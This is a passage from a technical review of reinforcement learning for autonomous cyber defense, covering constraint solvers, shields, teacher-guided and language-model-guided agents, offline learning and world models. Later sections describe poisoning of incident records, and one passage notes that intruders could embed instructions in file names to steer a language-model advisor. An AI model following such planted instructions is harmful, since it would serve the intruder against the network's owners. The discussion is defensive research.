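*Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) presents an early version of this idea in cyber defense. The method combines a PPO agent with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist.

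The simulated network resembles a smart grid, with 100 devices in one version and 200 in another. Detectors watch the connections between devices and give each device a risk score. The detectors use energy, so the defender can't run them all at once. The defender chooses from 14 actions. These change the number of active detectors, change the risk score above which the defender wipes and reinstalls a device, reinstall devices immediately, or do nothing. The intruder wins by taking over more than half the devices.

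When the agent proposes running more detectors, the solver looks for a selection that stays within the expected energy limit and keeps a minimum number of detectors running on every device. If no such selection exists, the agent receives a penalty and proposes another action in the same time step. The agent learns from the penalty, and the network never carries out the rejected action.

The agent can check other limits only after it acts. These are how much energy it used and whether it lost too much by reinstalling healthy devices. The second check matters most to users, and it has to come afterward because reinstalling a device is the only way in this network to be sure whether it was compromised. Dutta and colleagues describe their design as guaranteeing that the agent meets all its requirements, but that claim is too strong because the agent detects violations of these limits only after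 they happen.

The agent was tested against a Naive attacker that spreads at random, a Stealthy one that spreads more slowly and keeps risk scores low, and an Aggressive one that combines stealth with speed. The attackers took over half the network in fewer than 1% of tests. Checking actions beforehand raised the average reward in every comparison, by 17% against the Naive attacker on the larger network and by as much as 70% against the Stealthy one. Against the Aggressive attacker, the agent earned over 80% of the maximum reward within 110 training episodes of 1,000 steps.

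That is good evidence that rejecting impossible plans helps an agent learn. It is weaker evidence of safety, because Dutta and colleagues report rewards and the time taken to stop attacks, but not how often the agent broke the limits it checked afterwards. They tested the method on two simulated networks, so an operator can't tell from the results how it would perform under a real grid's requirements. They propose testing it on larger sets of requirements as one of the next steps.

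### When the rule forbids the move the defender needs

*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) uses the same mathematics to judge a network's design before anyone deploys a defender on it. The example network has a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The intruder starts on the gateway and can spread to connected machines. It can also try to knock out machines it already controls, but only twice in total. The defender can inspect a machine, isolate it, reconnect it in a clean state, or repair one that the intruder has knocked out.

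The defender must never let the intruder hold or disable the database and the backup server at the same time. It must also keep at least three of the five machines active, meaning neither isolated nor knocked out.

A short sequence of moves in the paper shows how awkward the second rule can be. The intruder spreads to the workstation and then the database. The defender isolates the database, and the intruder disables the workstation. The intruder still controls the gateway, and exactly three machines are active.

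Isolating the gateway now would leave the intruder with no machines, but the shield blocks it because only two machines would remain active. The shield also blocks waiting, because the intruder could then knock out the gateway and break the rule. Under the game's rules, at most two of the defender's 25 actions are safe here, reconnecting the database and repairing the workstation, and both leave the intruder on the gateway. If the rule required only two active machines, the defender could isolate the gateway and end the attack.

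Hsain and Almuhammadi tested that change along with three others. For each version, they trained a defender and an intruder against each other, kept both within the limits of the game, and measured the average share of machines that were clean:

| Version of the network or rules | Defender actions the shield allows | Clean machines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 72% | 54% |
| Two active machines are enough | 82% | 78% |
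| Intruder can knock out machines without limit | 46% | 48% |
| Direct link from gateway to workstation removed | 73% | 81% |
| Almost all machines connected to each other | 71% | 23% |

In all five versions, the program proved that a defender can follow the rules against any intruder the model allows. But the share of clean machines ranged from 23% to 81%, so a shield can enforce every rule while the intruder controls most of the network.

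Loosening the rule raised the share of clean machines from 54% to 78%, but partly by allowing more outages. If the organisation needs three machines, a guarantee of two is not enough. Removing the forgotten remote-access link from the gateway to the workstation did slightly better without changing the rule. Similarly, the two-server company from the earlier example can either let the defender risk its last server or buy a third.

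An intruder who learns the rules might exploit them. In the sequence above, knocking out the workstation was enough to protect the intruder's position on the gateway. In the version without a limit on such attacks, the shield allows the defender only 46% of its actions, which also suggests that the rules can be exploited. The guarantee still holds, because the program that solves the game already assumes the worst possible opponent, including one who knows the shield exactly. But the intruder gains freedom to do anything the rules don't cover, such as copying data from a machine the defender isn't allowed to isolate.

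The number of positions is another obstacle. The five-machine game has 150,000, and each extra machine multiplies that by five, so the 13 machines of Challenge 2 would give about 59 billion under the same rules. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this by modelling only what the rule concerns, as the authentication example did by counting servers. But the simpler model can't represent whether the intruder is anywhere near a server, so it has to allow for the worst case and forbids isolation more often than necessary.

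### When the shield can't see the intruder

Hsain and Almuhammadi assume that both sides see everything and that every action works. A real defender usually knows which servers are running, so a rule about the last working server is fairly easy to enforce. A rule against isolating a critical server that isn't compromised is much harder to enforce, because alerts give only uncertain evidence of whether a server is compromised.

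Researchers have extended shielding to problems with hidden states, under explicit assumptions about the model. One cautious approach tracks every state that could explain the observations so far and allows an action only if it's safe in all of them. With a rule against isolating healthy servers, this shield would never let the defender isolate a server, because any alert might be false and the server could always be healthy.

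A shield can instead require a minimum probability that the server is compromised. Suppose 1% of servers are compromised before any alert. If the detector catches 99% of compromised servers and raises a false alert on 1% of healthy ones, an alert raises the odds to

(1/99) × (0.99/0.01) = 1

or a probability of 50%. A shield that requires 90% would wait for more evidence.

The answer depends heavily on the false-alert rate. At the 3.3% that Nyberg and colleagues found with simulated users present, the same alert gives a probability of only 23%. A shield set with the wrong rate would therefore allow far more needless isolations than its threshold suggests. Even with the right rate, a 90% threshold allows up to one isolation in ten to hit a healthy server. That may be a sensible trade-off, but it is a much weaker guarantee than ruling out such isolations entirely.

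### Rules that the agent learns

Constraints and shields require someone to write the rules down. Alshiekh and colleagues consider some advance knowledge of which actions are unsafe necessary when safety depends on the situation. On a large network, though, the engineers may not know that an old application stops working whenever a certain connection drops.

The agent that Dutta and colleagues designed can add its own rules. If ending a certain connection repeatedly causes unacceptable losses, the agent adds a rule against ending it, which the solver enforces from then on. Because one loss might be a coincidence, the agent adds the rule only after it has seen the same result a fixed number of times.

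If the agent needs five outages to learn a rule, users suffer all five before the rule exists. That could be acceptable when a lost connection comes back within a minute. But if isolating an old controller ruins it permanently, the agent will learn the rule too late to protect that controller, unless it can learn from a copy of the controller or from someone else's accident.

A learned shield can also be too permissive. If 1,000 isolations of similar machines have caused no serious damage, the true chance of damage could still be as high as about 0.3% per isolation (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a defender that isolates ten machines a day would cause serious damage roughly once a month. This bound also holds only if the next machine resembles the previous ones, and the machines most likely to break in an unusual way are often unlike any others on the network.

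An intruder could influence the rules an agent learns from losses. An intruder who disrupts a service each time the defender isolates a particular machine might teach the agent that isolating it is harmful. The agent would then follow a rule that protects the intruder's machine, and an engineer would have to review the learned rules to notice.

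## Learning from teachers and recorded incidents

A shield can block actions that engineers know to be dangerous, but the agent still has to find the good actions among the rest. Trained programs, language models and records of past incidents already contain some of the knowledge it needs, and each can replace some of the agent's own trials. How much harm this avoids depends on whether the outside knowledge is right and on who chooses the actions while the agent is learning.

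### Four ways to use a teacher

Early work on teachers relied on imitation, where the agent learns to copy a teacher's recorded decisions before it acts for itself. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025) point out that the record has to cover every unusual situation, and that an agent whose teacher doesn't fit the environment has to unlearn what it copied. They had the teacher give advice during training instead, and compared four ways of using that advice in CybORG.

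Their teacher was another reinforcement learning agent trained for only 100 episodes. It was good enough to help a new student, but the student could still overtake it. They trained ten agents for 500 episodes with each technique and compared them with PPO agents that had no teacher. Their scores are on a positive scale, where higher is better, so they can't be compared with the negative scores in other studies of Challenge 2.

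Reward shaping adds points for following the teacher's advice. The agent earned an extra 2.5 points for choosing the teacher's action and 1 point for choosing another action on the same machine. One version stopped the bonus after 40 episodes, and another reduced it by 10% after every eight episodes. Neither learned noticeably better than plain PPO, and all three reached about 60 by the end.

Action masking changes what the agent does by multiplying the probability of every action the teacher didn't recommend by a number c. At c = 0 the agent can only follow the teacher, and at c = 1 it acts independently. When Tholl and colleagues raised c gradually, the agents' scores started at about 50 and fell to about 40 as the advice faded.

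A fall is likely because even a slight loosening of the mask returns most decisions to an agent that may have learned little while the teacher was choosing. Suppose an agent has 100 actions and hasn't yet learned to prefer any of them. At c = 0 it always takes the recommended action. At c = 0.25 that action has a weight of 1 and the other 99 have a combined weight of 24.75, so the agent takes the recommended action less than 4% of the time. With a milder mask, which allowed any action on the machine the teacher had picked, the agent started lower but fell less.

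An auxiliary loss adjusts the agent's policy directly. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, and the teacher adds a term to it:

L = σ L_PPO + (1 − σ) [ −log π(a_T | o) ]

Here a_T is the teacher's action. The added term is about 4.6 if the agent gives that action a probability of 1%, and about 0.1 at 90%. The weight σ started at 0 and rose by 0.25 every eight episodes, so the agent at first learned only from the teacher. Tholl and colleagues also increased the entropy bonus as the advice faded, so that the agent would explore beyond what the teacher had shown it. These agents matched the teacher by about episode 20, while plain PPO needed about 110 episodes. Plain PPO caught up with these agents by about episode 180.

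Feature space modification adds the recommendation to the agent's observation. It brought no noticeable improvement in any of three encodings. Tholl and colleagues examined the agents with LIME, a method that estimates how much each input affects a decision. In one version, the input for the recommended action had become the second most influential by episode 500, but the action wasn't among the four the agent was most likely to choose, so the advice affected the agent's decisions even though the agent hadn't learned to follow it.

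Of the four techniques, only masking protects the network as soon as the agent starts acting. An agent with an auxiliary loss still acts almost at random until training has changed its policy, and on a live network its actions during those first twenty episodes would affect real systems.

Including the teacher's own 100 episodes of training, the teacher and student together needed about 120 episodes to reach a level that plain PPO reached in 110. Tholl and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires two rounds of training. The approach would reduce real harm if the teacher could make its mistakes in a simulator, or if one teacher taught many students.

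### A language model as the teacher

A language model already has some knowledge of security, so it doesn't need training on the network first. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) first tested four small open models trained on security material. Each of the 100 test questions described the state of a network and asked for the best action. The best model, Cyber-Risk-Llama8B, scored 45.5 out of 100 when the information came as a structured list, but only 18 when it came as sentences.

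Tholl and colleagues scored these answers by hand because automatic text-similarity scores had been misleading. In one question, the right answer was to restore a compromised operational machine. One model's proposal to allow traffic to an enterprise server scored higher than a sensible suggestion to patch a suspicious workstation.

The chosen model often prioritised machines with "enterprise" in their names over the operational server, despite instructions to the contrary, so the researchers replaced all names with neutral labels. It also favoured machines listed early, so they put the most important ones first and added each machine's distance from the operational server.

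The model answers in text, and a program converts the reply into an action by searching it for the first valid machine and the first valid action. If either is missing, the program compares the reply with every valid name and takes the closest match. This always produces an action, even from a confused reply, which is convenient in a simulator. On a production network, it would be safer to discard a reply that names no valid machine.

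Before using the language model, Tholl and colleagues tested combinations of techniques with a teacher that needed less compute, again a trained agent. Combining masking with an auxiliary loss worked best, because the mask helps the agent perform well from the start and the loss trains it to continue doing so. Masking with feature space modification started equally well but performed worse than plain PPO once the advice stopped.

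The language model teacher's advice stayed at full strength for 32 episodes and ended by episode 64. The agent started well but became far too confident. After 80 episodes of learning only from the teacher, an agent gave one action a probability of 99.96% and the next most likely action 0.03%. An agent that had trained alone for 10,000 episodes gave its top two actions probabilities of 55% and 22%.

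Such confidence stalls later learning, because PPO updates the policy using only the actions the agent takes. At 99.96%, the agent tries something else about once in 2,500 decisions. Even if it finds a better action, PPO's clipping slows the rise in that action's probability. At 20% growth per update, the probability would need about 32 updates to climb from 0.03% to 10%, and the agent would have to try the action in each of those batches. Tholl and colleagues add that small changes in the network's output can abruptly shift such a lopsided policy. Their guided agents' scores did vary much more than those of plain PPO, especially between episodes 5,200 and 6,600.

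They then took more information from the language model. As it writes a reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so one reply shows how strongly it favours each action and each machine. The program multiplies the two:

P(action, machine) = P(action) × P(machine)

After rescaling, this gives a probability for every available action, and the auxiliary loss pulls the agent's policy towards this distribution instead of a single action. Just after the advice ended, these agents averaged about 68, compared with 59 for agents that had received one recommendation at a time. They had started at about 55, while plain PPO started at 25, and they settled on a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner. The final policies were about equally good.

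The multiplication assumes that the best machine doesn't depend on the action. If the model gave similar weight to restoring a workstation and analysing the operational server, the product could also give substantial weight to restoring the operational server, which was not one of the model's suggestions.

The language model is also slow. A new reply took about 3.7 seconds on a high-end AI server, while a PPO agent decides in milliseconds.

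### Ask the Expert

A mask lets the teacher's mistakes reach the network. *Ask the Expert* prevents this by letting the language model influence only the rewards during training. Martinez and colleagues built it around "hard states", the moments when an intrusion has just spread to another machine.

At each step, a program reads which machines are causing penalties and compares the list with the previous one:

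Sₜ = Compromisedₜ \ Compromisedₜ₋₁

Sₜ contains the newly compromised machines. If there are any, the program stores the situation, the agent's action and the change in reward. It keeps the latest 200 cases. Martinez and colleagues describe this breakdown of the reward as visible to the defender, but on a production network someone would have to detect the compromises first.

Every ten batches of training, the program picks up to 20 recent cases, starting with those where the reward fell most. No machine can account for more than three cases, so the machines that appear most often don't dominate the selection. The language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, receives these cases along with its earlier suggestions and their results. In both Challenge 1 and Challenge 2, it can recommend analysing a machine, removing the intruder from it or restoring it, and in Challenge 1 it can also suggest a decoy.

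The program turns the advice into a small bonus. It goes back through the latest batch, finds the steps where an intrusion had just spread, and changes the reward if the agent's action matched the advice:

r̃ = r + 0.01 w

The weight w is 1 for the recommended action. Restore, Remove and Analyse on the same machine have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, even if the language model didn't suggest them. A Restore that matches the advice therefore changes a reward of −1 to −0.99. PPO learns from the adjusted rewards as usual. The advice expires after a fixed number of batches, and the finished agent never uses the language model.

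Martinez and colleagues compared this with potential-based reward shaping, which rewards improvements in the situation instead of particular actions. It needs a potential Φ, a score for how good a situation is. Theirs is the negative of a threat score that rises with the severity of each visible compromise and the importance of the machine. The adjusted reward is

r′ = r + λ [ γ Φ(o′) − Φ(o) ]

where o and o′ are the observations before and after the action, and λ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose an intrusion raises the threat score from 0 to 3, and a Restore brings it back to 0. With λ at 1, and ignoring the discount, the agent loses 3 points and then gains 3. It can't profit by letting machines fall and cleaning them again. Over an episode of T steps, the adjustments add up to

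λ [ γᵀ Φ(o_T) − Φ(o₀) ]

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, the total shaping reward depends only on the starting potential, which the agent can't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the best policy therefore stays the same. The bonus in *Ask the Expert* has no such guarantee, and Martinez and colleagues don't claim one. In principle, an agent could gain by letting an intrusion spread to collect bonuses, but each bonus is worth only 0.01 points, and the penalties would be far larger.

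These are the average scores per episode in Challenge 2, with the best of three settings of λ for potential-based shaping:

| Attacker and training steps | Ask the Expert | Plain PPO | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B_line, 100,000 | −61.3 | −89.7 | −88.1 |
| B_line, 300,000 | −17.9 | −21.5 | −24.7 |
| Meander, 100,000 | −98.8 | −139.9 | −132.7 |
| Meander, 300,000 | −28.6 | −30.4 | −34.2 |

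The advised agents led plain PPO early on by 28 points against B_line and 41 against Meander, but by the end these leads had shrunk to 3.6 and 1.8 points. Each score comes from 20 test episodes, and Martinez and colleagues don't state how many agents they trained, so the final differences could be due to chance. A large gap remained only in Challenge 1 against Meander, where the advised agents scored −9.7 and plain PPO scored −27.7.

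It isn't clear how much of the early lead came from the language model. The first query comes after 20 batches of 2,048 steps, so the agents had received advice only three times by step 100,000, and about 13 times by the end. In Challenge 1 against B_line, the advised agents were already 36 points ahead at step 50,000, after a single query. Other parts of the method could explain some of this lead. Restore and Remove earn a weak bonus before the first query. After each query, restoring a newly compromised machine that isn't in the model's response earns the full bonus. The prompts also described the type of attacker, which plain PPO had to learn through training. Martinez and colleagues didn't test these parts separately.

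It is also surprising that Martinez and colleagues' bonus of 0.01 helped when Tholl and colleagues' bonus of 2.5 did not. The two experiments used different teachers, and Martinez and colleagues rewarded only the steps where an intrusion had just spread, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered.

PPO still chooses every action during training, so a bad recommendation can add at most 0.01 to a reward, and a good one can't stop the agent from restoring a healthy operational server. The agent plays about 410 episodes before the language model gives any advice, and at step 100,000 it was still losing 61 points per episode to B_line. This kind of advice shortens the period of harmful exploration but doesn't prevent the harm.

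### Learning from a fixed record

Offline reinforcement learning avoids live trials altogether. The agent learns from a fixed data set of past decisions:

D = { (s, a, r, s′) }

Each entry in an offline data set contains a situation, the action someone took, the reward and the next situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines such a data set as a collection of trajectories from some behavioural policy, which for a network could be a team of analysts or a playbook. Hammar uses "offline" more loosely for Challenge 2 methods that need hours of training in advance, although most of those agents explore freely in the simulator.

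The simplest use of the record is behavioural cloning, which trains the agent to give the recorded actions a high probability. *ContextBuddy* (2025) applies imitation to alert investigation. It records which information analysts request, such as packet counts or message content, and learns a policy that makes similar requests. Mistakes in imitation do little damage here because an unnecessary request doesn't disconnect any users.

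Errors matter more when an agent's actions change the network. If an agent trained to copy analysts departs from their behaviour in 1% of its decisions, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. After a departure, it may face a situation that no analyst recorded. It also learns the analysts' mistakes.

Offline reinforcement learning uses the recorded rewards to search for a policy better than the analysts' average behaviour. Q-learning seems suited to this because it can learn from anyone's decisions, but its update rule values the next situation by the best action available there, including actions that nobody took. The neural network has no data on the results of those actions, so some of its estimates will be too high, and taking the maximum favours these. An agent on a live network would try the overrated action and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot,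 so the error remains and spreads to the estimates for situations that lead there.

Suppose analysts have always responded to a certain alert by restoring the server, with an average return of −2, and have never isolated it. Isolation would return −10, but the network estimates −1. An agent that trusts these estimates will isolate the server.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the loss for each recorded decision:

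penalty = α [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_D) ]

The sum covers all actions, a_D is the recorded one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Reducing it lowers the values of all actions, especially those with high estimates, and raises the value of the recorded action. The ordinary Q-learning loss meanwhile pulls the recorded action back towards its observed return. With α at 1, a squared-error loss with a factor of one half and a learning rate of 0.5, the example develops like this:

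| | Restore (recorded) | Isolate (never tried) |
|---|---:|---:|
| True return | −2 | −10 |
| Initial estimate | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| After one correction | −1.63 | −1.37 |
| After two corrections | −1.53 | −1.65 |

After two corrections the agent prefers Restore. Further corrections keep lowering the estimated value of Isolate, while that of Restore moves back towards −2. These corrections don't depend on whether isolation is actually harmful. If isolating the server would really have returned −0.5, the calculation would be the same, and the agent would reject the better response. Conservative learning keeps the agent close to what people have already done, which is safe only if they responded reasonably well.

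*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) uses conservative Q-learning (CQL) in healthcare, where letting an untrained agent collect data isn't acceptable. Its records cover only a small part of the possible situations, and ordinary Q-learning would tend to overestimate the value of actions in the rest.

The gain over plain imitation can be modest. In standard tests with simulated walking robots, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports an average score of 54.2 for CQL and 47.7 for behavioural cloning. A decision transformer scored 74.7. The decision transformer treats the record as a sequence, much as a language model treats text, and predicts the next action from the recent past and the return the operator specifies.

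### Tests in cyber defense

Few published studies test offline learning for network defense, and some of them cover only attack detection. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Network Intrusion Detection via Decision Transformers*, trained a decision transformer on public recordings of network traffic. After each packet, the model can label the traffic malicious or harmless, or wait for more evidence, and it is penalized for delay. They report that it was more accurate and decided faster than several baselines.

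Detection is well suited to learning from recorded incidents. The recordings are labelled, so a program can calculate the reward for any decision, including ones nobody made, and classifying a packet doesn't change the packets that follow. Isolating a server is harder to learn this way because it changes the traffic that follows, and the reward for isolating it can't be worked out from labels in a recording.

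*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Wei, Bierbrauer and colleagues, 2024) describes a more relevant test, on an imitation of a military network shared by several allied forces. In the scenario, an outside adversary coerces an employee, who logs into a database with a weak administrator password and smuggles data out inside ping messages, which computers normally use to check connections. The test used ten machines, and other users worked with the database legitimately during the attack.

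The defender could do nothing, change a user's database password, shut down the database server, or ask a human operator. Asking the operator improved accuracy but took longer. The defender saw only which command someone had run, so a legitimate login looked the same as the insider's. It lost points when the insider succeeded or a legitimate user failed, from 1 point for a login to 3 for moving data out.

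Wei and colleagues recorded what happened while the defender acted at random. They counted how often each action led to each next state, estimated the rewards in the same way, and calculated the best policy from these estimates. At first, the agent did better than a myopic policy at stopping theft while keeping the database available to authorised users. They conclude that the agent would have to retrain periodically as attackers changed their behaviour.

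This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from one scenario with four actions and a weak baseline. The data also came from random exploration, which covers all four actions well. Collecting data this way on a production network would mean shutting down the database at random.

Wei and colleagues' reward estimates show how a log can mislead an agent. After a successful legitimate login, the estimate is about −0.40 for doing nothing and about −0.20 for shutting down the database. An agent that relied only on these estimates would prefer the shutdown to doing nothing, and so would shut out a user who had done nothing wrong. One possible reason is that Wei and colleagues couldn't collect the status of machines that the defender had disconnected, so some of the harm may be missing from the log.

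### What incident records lack

Records from real organisations contain much less variety than random trials. In *Incident Memory*, Agrawal and Suresh Babu (2026) analysed a log of 24,918 IT support incidents, most of them probably unrelated to intrusions. They extracted 39 playbooks (ordered sequences of steps), which covered 84% of the 6,934 incidents held out for testing. The next step was highly predictable from the incident type and the previous step.

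Such regularity makes the staff easy to imitate, but it also leaves few alternatives in the log to compare, so offline learning has little chance of finding a better response. If security teams are equally consistent, their records will contain the outcomes of the usual response and almost none from other responses.

Serious attacks are rarer still. If one incident in 1,000 involved a certain attack, a log of this size would contain about 25 examples, and they might all show the same response. Public collections are also small. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) uses 25 incidents from four published data sets in its evaluation. They include reference responses. The paper counts an incident as resolved only if the forensic evidence survives.

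Many recordings can't show the effect of an action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Distribution-Grid Protection* (2026) uses an archive of simulated measurements to train an agent to disconnect faulty power lines. Whichever line the agent disconnects, the next measurement is the one already in the archive. A recording of network alerts has the same limit, so the recorded intruder still attacks the database even if the agent has just chosen to isolate it.

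Even when both responses appear in the record, their results may not be comparable. Suppose analysts isolate a server in 100 severe incidents and only monitor it in 900 mild ones. In the severe incidents, the defender loses 8 points on average and would have lost 12 without isolation. In the mild ones, it loses 1. If the analysts judged severity from phone calls that were never logged, the alerts will look the same in the data, but isolation will appear to lose 8 points and monitoring only 1. An agent trained on this data would learn never to isolate the server. CQL can't prevent this, because the record contains plenty of examples of both actions.

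Recorded outcomes are also unreliable. An analyst may close a case as a false alarm while the intruder stays in the network for weeks, and the log will then list doing nothing as a success. Intrusions that nobody notices leave no incident record.

### Poisoned records

An intruder can deliberately corrupt the records. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of attack. In trajectory-level poisoning, the attacker interferes while the data is being collected, and each change can affect everything that follows. In transition-level poisoning, the attacker alters individual entries after collection.

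On a network, an attacker could plausibly corrupt incident records by making an effective response look harmful, a trick that could also corrupt an agent's learned rules. An intruder who reaches the log server could rewrite the records directly.

Liu and colleagues limit the damage by adding random noise during training, so that no small group of records can change the policy much. If an attacker changes up to a given number of records, the poisoned policy π̃ still satisfies

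J(π̃) ≥ e^(−ε) [ J(π) − b δ ]

where π is the policy from clean data, b is the largest possible total reward, and rewards add up to at least zero. The numbers ε and δ measure how strongly the result of training can depend on the changed records. If δ is negligible and ε is 0.69, the poisoned policy keeps at least half of its expected reward. Liu and colleagues report a guarantee of this strength with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% in earlier work.

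A guarantee about average performance may not protect a network defender against a rare attack. In a log of 24,918 incidents, 7% is more than 1,700, but an intruder planning one rare attack would need to change only the 25 or so records that resemble it. The attack could then succeed while the defender's average score hardly changed and the guarantee still held. Liu and colleagues also offer a guarantee for single decisions, which says that policies trained on clean and poisoned data will, with high probability, choose the same action in a given situation. This is closer to what a network owner needs, although it can only preserve the action that the clean data would have taught, whether good or bad.

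Language-model teachers have a similar weakness. Tholl and colleagues' prompt includes the names of suspicious files on each machine, and an intruder can choose those names. A file name that contains an instruction might change the model's advice, and the agent would follow that advice while the mask is at full strength. Tholl and colleagues leave protecting the model against such attacks to future work. *Ask the Expert* is less exposed to this attack because its prompts list machines, actions and results instead of including text from the machines.

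## Learning from few interactions with a real network

A record of past incidents can't show what happens when a defender does something nobody has tried before. To find out, the agent has to act on real machines, where every trial takes seconds and may interrupt someone's work. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent uses its experience to train a world model, which predicts how the network responds, and then does most of its practice inside that model so that it can learn more from each real trial.

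### Rehearsing in a learned model

Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts on the real network for a while and stores its observations, actions and rewards.
2. A program trains the world model to predict the stored observations and rewards.
3. The agent practises in the model. Starting from a stored situation, it picks an action, the model predicts the result, and the agent picks its next action from there.
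4. The learning algorithm updates the policy from these rehearsals, and the agent returns to the real network with the new policy.

An agent with a world model needs fewer real interactions because it reuses experience. The PPO agents that Martinez and colleagues trained discarded each batch after six passes. An agent with a world model can keep training the model on a batch for as long as the batch is stored, and it can start many rehearsals from each stored situation. If it collects 800 real steps and starts one 30-step rehearsal from each, it gets 24,000 steps of practice.

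A simulator also lets an agent practise, but before training, an engineer has to write its rules or, as Hammar and Stadler did, choose a statistical model and fit it to measurements. A world model learns from the agent's own experience and improves as that experience grows. But it has no experience to learn from at first, so the agent's first trials on the network are no safer than those of any other untrained agent.

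### How errors grow during a rehearsal

In a rehearsal, each prediction becomes the input for the next one, so a mistake affects everything after it. Suppose the model gets each step right with probability 1 − ε, and one mistake spoils the rest of the rehearsal. The chance that a rehearsal of H steps is right throughout is

(1 − ε)^H

With ε at 1%, that is 90% for 10 steps, 74% for 30 and 37% for 100.

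Training also favours actions that the model wrongly predicts will turn out well. If the model has no data on isolating the database server, it may predict that doing so is harmless when it isn't. The agent then learns in rehearsal to isolate the server, and does so on the real network. That trial corrects the model, but only after users have lost the database. An agent that learns only from a fixed record can make the same error about untried actions, and it collects no new data to correct it.

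Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, prove a bound on the error when a model predicts how many actions it will take to recover from an attack:

| J̃ − J | ≤ η · J̃max · Jmax

J is the true expected number of actions needed to recover from a given state, J̃ is the model's estimate, and Jmax and J̃max are their largest values over all states. η limits how far the model's probabilities for the next state can differ from the true ones, summed over all states. If η is 0.01 and Jmax and J̃max are both 10, the estimate is off by at most one action. Doubling both maximums to 20 quadruples the bound, so the estimate could be off by up to four actions.

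Designers therefore keep simulated rollouts short and use a value function to estimate the reward after the last simulated step. This limits the error but doesn't remove it, because the value function learns from the same rollouts.

### Training a defender on running machines

Du and Kiekintveld built FOE-Dreamer (Factored Opponent-Enhanced Dreamer) to learn this way on the eight-machine test network described earlier. Dreamer is a family of world-model algorithms that learned video games and robot movement with much less experience than other methods needed. Du and Kiekintveld know of no earlier work that used one to defend a network.

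The machines run real services with real vulnerabilities. A program called GHOSTS imitates users who browse websites, log in remotely, query the database and copy files. In one setting, each user picks an action independently at every step. In the other, users alternate between bursts of work and pauses. An episode lasts 100 five-second steps, or about eight minutes. Eight identical copies of the network ran in parallel for three days, and a single graphics processor handled the learning. Du and Kiekintveld repeated the training from five random starting points (seeds).

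The world model summarises the network in latent variables, numbers whose meaning the program works out during training. FOE-Dreamer keeps three groups of them apart:

- z covers what the defender can change, such as which machines are isolated. The model predicts it from the previous z and u and the defender's last action.
- u covers user activity. The model predicts it from the previous u alone.
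- τ describes the attacker. A separate network computes it from the last ten observations and defender actions, which span 50 seconds.

Dividing a model's variables into separate sets helps the agent work out what caused a change. If alerts jump just as the defender isolates a machine and an employee logs in, a model with a single set of variables has no built-in basis for linking the alerts to one event rather than the other.

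Training the world model reduces the loss

L = −log p(o | z, u) − log p(r | z, u, τ) + β₁ KL(z) + β₂ KL(u)

The first two terms are large if the model gives a low probability to the observation o or the reward r that occurred. Each KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the model's prediction of a variable is from the value it infers after the observation. The weights β₁ and β₂ were 1 and 0.5.

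The attacker variables τ have their own training task, in which a program uses them to predict the attacker's next action and its target. The correct answers come from the test network, which runs the attack. The policy never receives these answers. It uses z and τ to choose actions, and after training it needs only what a defender can observe.

Du and Kiekintveld then checked whether u and z had separated as intended. A simple linear model using u explained 72% to 79% of the variation in user activity, while one using z explained only 14% to 18%. The defender's action could be recovered from z 71% of the time and from u 21% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance.

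The separation has a safety weakness because the model predicts u without using the defender's actions. When the defender isolates a server, the imagined users working on it carry on as before, whereas real users lose their sessions and their failed attempts to connect raise new alerts. Du and Kiekintveld acknowledge that isolating and rebooting machines break the assumption. The model can still learn that isolating a busy machine brings a penalty, because it predicts reward from both z and u.

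Rehearsals ran for 30 steps, or two and a half minutes of network time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimated value of everything after step 30 is still weighted at 74%, so the estimated return of a rehearsal depends a good deal on the value function.

### Results against two attackers

Du and Kiekintveld compared FOE-Dreamer with Rainbow, which combines several improvements to Q-learning, and IQN, which learns the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. Both had the same observations, actions and three days of training. The expert rules set out two decoys at the start, isolate any machine that triggers a decoy or raises an escalation alert, and reboot it once if it stays quiet. The table gives the average score per episode, where zero is perfect, and the standard deviation across seeds, and includes two reduced versions of FOE-Dreamer.

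| Defender | Avoidant attacker | Enticed attacker |
|---|---:|---:|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 ± 7 | −38 ± 5 |
| Without separate user variables | −62 ± 12 | −48 ± 11 |
| Also without the attacker model | −78 ± 16 | −58 ± 14 |
| Rainbow | −102 ± 20 | −76 ± 17 |
| IQN | −118 ± 26 | −84 ± 21 |
| Expert rules | −138 ± 18 | −88 ± 15 |
| Random actions | −152 ± 28 | −242 ± 38 |
| No action | −178 ± 24 | −285 ± 32 |

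FOE-Dreamer lost about half as much as Rainbow against both attackers, a difference much larger than the variation between seeds. Its advantage over the expert rules is less impressive against the Avoidant attacker, because those rules barely beat random actions there. The comparison did not include PPO.

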